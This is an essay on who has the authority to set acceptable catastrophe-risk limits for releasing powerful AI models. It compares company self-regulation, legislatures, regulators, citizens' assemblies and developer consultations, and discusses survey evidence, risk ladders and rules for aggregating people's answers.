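Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for combinations that cause ethical problems. For the release of a powerful AI model, the result might look like this:

| Person | Bears the risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
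| The developer's chief executive | Yes | Greatly | Yes |
| A programmer who uses the model at work | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| A patient whom the model might help to cure | Yes | Perhaps greatly | No |
| A farmer who has never used AI | Yes | Perhaps a little | No |

The chief executive and his children would also die in an extinction, which gives him a reason to be careful that a factory owner living far from his own pollution doesn't have. But he has much more to gain than the farmer. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-10,000 risk of death is equivalent to losing $1,000. If the release raises the value of his shares by $100 million, he gains 100,000 times that amount, while the farmer may get nothing for the same risk.

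Some of a developer's interests favour a stricter limit. A serious accident would ruin its reputation, and businesses may prefer to buy from a company they consider safe. These incentives work best for accidents the company could survive. They give it little reason to set its limit for extinction risk at one in a million rather than one in 1,000, because customers can't see the difference and the company will almost certainly never be held accountable for the extra risk.

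Governments also have conflicts of interest because they want economic growth and military advantage, aims that Khlaaf and Myers West fear will weaken safety standards. Koessler and colleagues still argue that regulators generally have better incentives than companies, because harm to outsiders doesn't appear in a company's accounts. That seems right for most countries most of the time, but governments' own conflicts are a reason to watch regulators too.

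### Is a company's own limit better than none?

If no regulator has set a limit, it is usually good for a developer to set its own. Koessler and colleagues write that "ideally regulators, but at least companies," should define risk thresholds. Without a threshold, the developer still accepts some level of risk, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

The four premises don't count against this. A driver needs nobody's permission to promise never to exceed 50 kilometres an hour, but the promise doesn't give him the right to drive at 50 past a school. Likewise, a developer needs no authority to promise never to release a model above a certain level of risk, but it does need authority to expose people to the risk that remains below that limit.

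People may sometimes act without authority because nobody else will. When traffic lights fail, a passer-by who starts directing cars can prevent accidents, and drivers ought to follow his signals. He shouldn't use the role to benefit himself, and he should stop when the police arrive. A developer can defend its limit in the same way if it treats the limit as temporary, explains it publicly and supports lawmakers who want to replace it. This defence is much weaker if the developer has lobbied to prevent regulation.

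The emergency argument is also getting weaker as governments begin to act. California and the European Union already require developers to explain their thresholds, so lawmakers could set the thresholds themselves.

### Does publishing a policy make a developer accountable?

Publishing a safety framework helps outsiders criticise the company and find mistakes. But the company is fully accountable only if someone else can also impose consequences. Most frameworks don't even make criticism easy. In its report *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

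Internal checks were also weak in the companies' written frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Many frameworks didn't make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it.

SaferAI scored only what the documents promised, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Anthropic and others have also changed their policies since the report came out in December 2025. For governance, the best score any company achieved on each criterion averaged 75%, against a median of 20%. Developers could therefore become much more accountable just by copying each other's best rules. The public still couldn't overrule them, though, and companies' own approval rules mostly leave the final decision to executives.

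### No government speaks for everyone

A limit set by the United States would bind American developers, but only about 4% of the people exposed to their models live there. Other countries may also have good reasons to want a different limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair may be catastrophic for a poorer one.

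A government's authority over this risk is therefore incomplete. A developer's is weaker still, since even Americans didn't choose its executives. When one country's factories pollute a river that flows into another, people expect the two governments, not the factory owners, to negotiate how much pollution is acceptable. An agreement on AI would need many more governments, and some of them don't represent their own citizens well. But any step toward one would give more of the people exposed to the risk a say in it.

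### What 166 experts thought

Experts on AI policy strongly oppose letting companies set thresholds alone. In their 2024 survey, published in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average answers:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
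| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
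| AI companies should provide input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should provide input | 1.04 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |

The experts rejected company control even as a temporary arrangement, which counts against the argument that developers should decide until governments are ready. They did want companies to contribute, and rated company input more highly than the public's. Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give useful answers, though people need less of it to say how much risk they will accept.

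Input from "the people most affected" also scored higher than input from the public, which is curious because the two groups are the same in a global catastrophe. Participants were probably thinking of other harms, such as discrimination, that affect some groups much more than others.

The sample limits how much we can conclude from these answers. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people. Of the 166 who took part, only about 127 answered the question about who should set thresholds. Most invitations went to members of the OECD's expert network, who already work on AI policy and may be more favourable to panels like their own. Of those who gave their location, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. Only 22% of those who named their sector worked in private companies. The survey also covered every kind of threshold, so some respondents could have been thinking of limits on computing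 power rather than on risk.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a separate survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. This makes it harder for a developer to claim that informed people accept companies setting their own thresholds, though it doesn't prove that companies have no right to do so.

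### Do people trust developers to decide?

Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians in the 2025 SARA survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Among respondents, 74% feared too little regulation more than too much, 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

In Minderoo's January 2026 poll of 2,010 Australians, 62% thought technology companies were more likely to be pursuing profit at any cost, while 28% thought they were probably working hard to put safeguards in place (Safe AI Campaign, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation*, 2026). Even among people who used AI, 54% chose profit. The exact figures deserve some caution because the question offered only two rather extreme descriptions and the campaign that published the poll wants stricter rules.

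The same poll asked who should be most responsible for managing AI's risks. Government came first with 38%, followed by AI companies with 27%, users and the general public with 12%, and international bodies with 9%. The support for companies is compatible with the low trust in them, because people can want a company to do the work of managing a risk, or to pay for it, without wanting it to choose the limit. For example, most people would say that an airline is responsible for maintaining its aircraft, but few would let it decide what crash rate is acceptable.

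The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll and the later poll that Austin cites showed that most Americans also want tighter regulation of AI. But support for a policy is weaker evidence about trust than the Australian answers are.

Trust is not quite the same as perceived legitimacy. A patient may trust her surgeon completely and still be furious if he operates without asking her. A better survey would ask people whether a company has the right to decide how much risk of catastrophe others should face, and whether their answer would change if the company were known to be careful. No one has asked this yet, but existing polls strongly suggest that developers lack perceived legitimacy in Australia, and give some reason to suspect the same in the United States.

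### The number, the body that picks it and the judge

When people argue about whether a limit is legitimate, some may mean the number itself, others the body that chose it, and others the body that judges whether a model meets it.

A developer can choose an acceptable limit through a bad process. It might choose a limit of one in a million that a well-informed public would also have chosen. People would then have no complaint about the level of risk, but they could still object that the developer is free to change the limit whenever it likes. A legislature could also follow a proper process and adopt a limit of one in 100, which citizens would have every reason to campaign against.

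*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes comparing the limits that leading companies have set out and deriving either a common number that covers them or a better procedure for finding one. It recommends expressing limits as expected harm, to let auditors compare companies and eventually let governments enforce the result. This would make the companies' limits more consistent, but a common number derived only from their proposals would also carry over their judgment of how much risk is acceptable. A public body could reasonably start from that number if it were free to reject it.

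The third role may matter most in practice. Suppose a legislature sets a limit of one in 10,000 but lets developers estimate their own risk. A developer whose model has a true risk of one in 1,000 could report one in 20,000 and release the model legally, in effect replacing the legislature's limit with its own.

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey preferred accredited third parties for this job (1.28), ahead of governments (0.89) and companies (0.79). Companies scored far higher here than on setting thresholds, partly because the statement didn't say they would judge alone. A developer has to test its own models anyway, so it can reasonably make the first estimate. Someone else should then be able to reject that estimate, which requires expertise and access to the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that regulators may even have to produce their own risk estimates.

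## How could the public take part in setting the limit?

A legislature or regulator could take the choice of a risk limit away from AI developers and still never ask the public about it. People could have a say in four main ways, which differ in what the public decides and who has to follow the result:

| Route | What the public decides | Who has to follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in statute | Who sits in the legislature or, in a referendum, whether to adopt the law | Developers |
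| A regulator that consults first | Nothing directly, but anyone can comment on a draft | Developers must obey the final rule, but the regulator need not follow the comments |
| A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | A recommendation, which could include a number | Nobody, unless a government promises to adopt it |
| A developer's own consultation | Answers to questions the developer has chosen | Nobody |

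### Limits set by legislatures and regulators

Legislatures have occasionally written a probability into law. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it told the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its standards for a type of factory if the most exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer was still one in a million or more. The figure only triggers a review, and the agency can allow a higher risk.

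In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists then learned to detect tiny traces of such substances, so the ban began to cover risks that hardly anyone worried about. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban in 1996. A fixed limit for AI could become outdated much faster.

California could make a limit binding by adding a maximum probability to its AI law, but voters would have little influence on the number because they choose legislators based on many issues. A referendum would give them more influence. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Voters could also accept or reject a proposed limit on AI risk, but somebody else would have to choose the number on the ballot.

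Regulators can revise a limit more easily, and they commonly define acceptable risk for food, medicines, nuclear power and aviation, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* adds that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. An agency can ask for comments before it decides, as American and British nuclear regulators did. But people choose whether to comment, and a large company can pay staff to write a detailed response, while a farmer who has never used AI probably won't hear about the consultation.

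The closest attempt at public participation in setting AI thresholds was an open consultation in 2024, which Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey of experts. Participants generally agreed that thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what it should be. The experts rated nine ways to justify a threshold and gave the least support to basing a risk threshold on people's preferences. A regulator that relied on similar experts might invite public comments and then give them little weight.

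### Assemblies chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems by using a lottery to choose a small group that resembles the population. Members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but its participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, so organisers can measure how opinions change.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for all four days of meetings. A lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics then picked 40 of the volunteers. The lottery could not correct for interest in AI, which was probably higher among people willing to spend two weekends discussing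 it.

The members questioned experts, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the 20 proposals specified a tolerable level of risk.

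Other assemblies have also dealt with different questions. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents met over three weekends to discuss how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*). A one-day meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh in spring 2026 led to a call for a citizens' assembly on AI (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

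An assembly has as much power as a government gives it. In 2017, South Korea's government promised to follow the recommendation of 471 citizens on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. The president had campaigned against the reactors, but 59.5% of the citizens voted to finish them and the government complied. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

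Setting a risk limit would suit a citizens' assembly better than many other jobs in AI governance. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well placed to decide how much risk a society should bear and to review later whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly placed to investigate technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. This matches the distinction between evaluating a risk and estimating it.

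### What developers have asked the public

Developers have consulted many more people than these assemblies, mostly about how a chatbot should behave.

In 2023, OpenAI gave 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI systems (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024)). It then set up a team to build public input into its models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a set. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the answers according to OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with participants, and it acknowledged that such an automated process may not provide enough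 legitimacy.

Anthropic went further in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, turned the most widely supported of the remaining statements into a "constitution", and trained a model to follow it. This model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

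This shows that public input can shape a working model without making it less capable. But the input had little lasting effect. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution with a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself, but no public input.

Meta's forums gave participants more time to think. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Broxmeyer explains in *Leading the Way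 in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that Meta published the results so that other companies, governments and researchers could use them. In October 2024, Meta held a second forum on generative AI, about AI agents that act on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in another forum on agents in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to doing so if users had to approve the final action (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*). People's tolerance of a risk may therefore depend on the safeguards against it, so a question about catastrophe would have to describe those safeguards.

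None of these exercises asked people what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. The closest was the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), for which 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Participants gave the highest priority to oversight, understanding and governance, ahead of any specific danger. But ranking concerns does not show how much risk people would accept.

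The organisers also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they could not act on it. That was understandable in an exercise meant to help design safety tests. But if organisers did the same when setting a risk limit, they would exclude the views of people who think the limit should be zero.

### How to ask for a tolerable probability

Few people have an exact figure in mind for the chance of catastrophe they would accept, so organisers would have to help them find one. A risk ladder lists probabilities in order and places something familiar beside each. This one uses the comparisons that Britain's Health and Safety Executive made for nuclear power, and adds an asteroid:

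| Chance each year | Chance within 80 years | Something with a similar yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | A worker dying in one of the more dangerous jobs |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | A person dying in a road accident |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.008% | A person being electrocuted at home |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00008% | An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hitting Earth |

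The middle column helps because a yearly risk of one in 1,000 sounds small until people add it up over a lifetime. The comparisons need more care because three of the four are everyday risks that kill one person or a few at a time. A good ladder would include more catastrophes, such as pandemics.

The layout of a ladder can also affect the answers. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller found in 1994 that people saw the same risk from radon or asbestos as more threatening when it appeared higher on the ladder. Organisers could test for this by giving groups ladders with different top and bottom rungs and comparing their answers.

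Paired choices make the trade-off clearer. A participant might choose between releasing a model now, with a stated chance of catastrophe, and waiting five years for a safer model with the same medical benefits. The organiser then changes only the probability. Suppose the participant accepts a chance of one in 100,000 but refuses one in 1,000. If she also refuses one in 10,000, her limit lies between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Three such questions can place anyone in one of eight bands, most of which span a factor of ten. To reduce anchoring, organisers should vary the starting figure and repeat some questions in a different order.

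Surveys could use both methods, but participants in an assembly would also have time to question experts. They could ask what "catastrophe" includes, who would get the benefits and whether a delay would make the model safer.

### Does discussion make people accept more risk?

People who discuss AI in these forums often come away more favourable to it. At Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. It also rose in Brazil and Germany, but by less than in Spain. On average, members of the Swiss assembly also viewed AI more favourably by the end.

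This does not mean they would tolerate a higher chance of catastrophe. Meta's participants discussed chatbots, and more of them said afterward than beforehand that they had used one, which may have improved their opinion. They also learned about problems, and in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. Only about 9% of the people first interviewed took part in the forum, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population.

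Discussion of other technologies has moved opinion in different directions. In the first survey for South Korea's nuclear exercise, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. Much of the later majority for finishing them may have come from the undecided. Even so, 53% of the final group wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. In Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, people in the discussion groups became more worried as they learned more. Neither a developer hoping for a looser limit nor campaigners hoping for a stricter one could therefore count on deliberation to produce it.

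Opinions may also be unstable. Many of the teams OpenAI funded found that views changed often, even from one day to the next. Organisers could ask the same people again a few weeks later to see whether their limits had moved by a factor of two or 1,000.

### The rule for combining answers

Suppose that five people have thought carefully and the highest chances of catastrophe they would accept are 0, 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The limit for the whole group depends on how the organisers combine these answers:

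| Rule | Limit | People exposed to more risk than they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must accept the limit | 0 | None |
| Four of the five must accept it | 0.0001%, or 1 in 1 million | One |
| Median | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Two |
| Mean | About 2.2%, or 1 in 45 | Four |

The five answers add up to 11.0101%, so their mean is about 2.2%. That is 220 times the median, because the person who answered 10% contributes almost all of it. If this person answered 50% instead, the mean would rise to about 10.2% and the median would stay the same. Using the mean therefore rewards exaggeration, and in this example four of the five people would reject the result.

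Unanimity has the opposite problem, since one person who answers zero can block everything. The median is a reasonable compromise. If each person always favours the option closer to their own limit, a majority would prefer the median to any other figure. But it overrules almost half the group on a matter of life and death. If people think exposing someone to an unwanted risk is worse than making someone wait for a benefit, they have a reason to require more than a bare majority.

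Huang and colleagues used a rule meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. They sorted participants into two groups whose members had similar opinions, estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures. Suppose 95% of an 800-member group and 40% of a 200-member group agree. Overall support is 84%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the 0.72 that a statement needed to enter the constitution.

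*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because a statement can pass with 15% of each group against it, and a very small minority may not show up as a separate group. One of OpenAI's teams met such a minority in every session, a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. For a risk limit, a similar rule would tend to favour the most cautious group, so organisers should announce the rule before anyone knows which limit it will produce.

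### Why power matters more than consultation

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic reports that he and his colleagues asked 103 students how strongly each of 45 imaginary news stories about a nuclear plant near their homes would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that local citizens and environmentalists had joined an advisory board with legal authority to close the plant.

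Some of this asymmetry makes sense. People would expect most plants, including many badly run ones, to go a year without an accident, so an accident-free year is weak evidence of good management. A cover-up is much stronger evidence of bad management. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found a similar asymmetry for genetically modified food in Britain, but the effect of each piece of news also depended on what people already thought of the technology.

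The students were reacting to imaginary news, so the study is only suggestive. But it gives developers reason to expect that people will put little trust in a consultation the company can ignore. A company could also use a consultation to mislead the public, by asking people how polite a chatbot should be, announcing that they had helped to shape its AI, and setting its risk limit in private. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. To avoid this suspicion, a developer could let an independent body write the questions, promise in advance to adopt any stricter limit that resulted, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce it.

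National procedures also leave out most of the people at risk. If an assembly in one country accepts a risk of one in 10,000 and an assembly in another accepts only one in a million, a model released in the first country exposes people in both to the higher risk. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that countries and companies would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Outside evaluators cannot provide that assurance if the developers engage them and define the risk thresholds, so they call for a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Such an assembly could tell governments what risk a cross-section of humanity would accept, but governments would still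 have to agree to enforce that limit.

Because a global assembly would take years, Landemore suggests that, as a stopgap, companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, followed by live online discussions and then by national and global assemblies. But the companies, which have the most to gain from a loose limit, would control the software that summarised the answers. Landemore admits that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy, and notes that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed. An independent body would at least need the original answers to check the summary.

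Developers can release new models every few months, which is too fast for an assembly to debate each one. But a limit of one in a million can apply to many models, so people could set it slowly, leave specialists to judge each model against it, and review it every year or two. In one of the projects OpenAI funded, 85% of participants, on average, supported a clause saying that a policy should change as AI and people's understanding of it develop.

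Emergencies need a different arrangement. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in one. For example, it might allow them to suspend a model for 30 days as soon as its estimated risk crosses the limit, but require a public hearing before the model returns.
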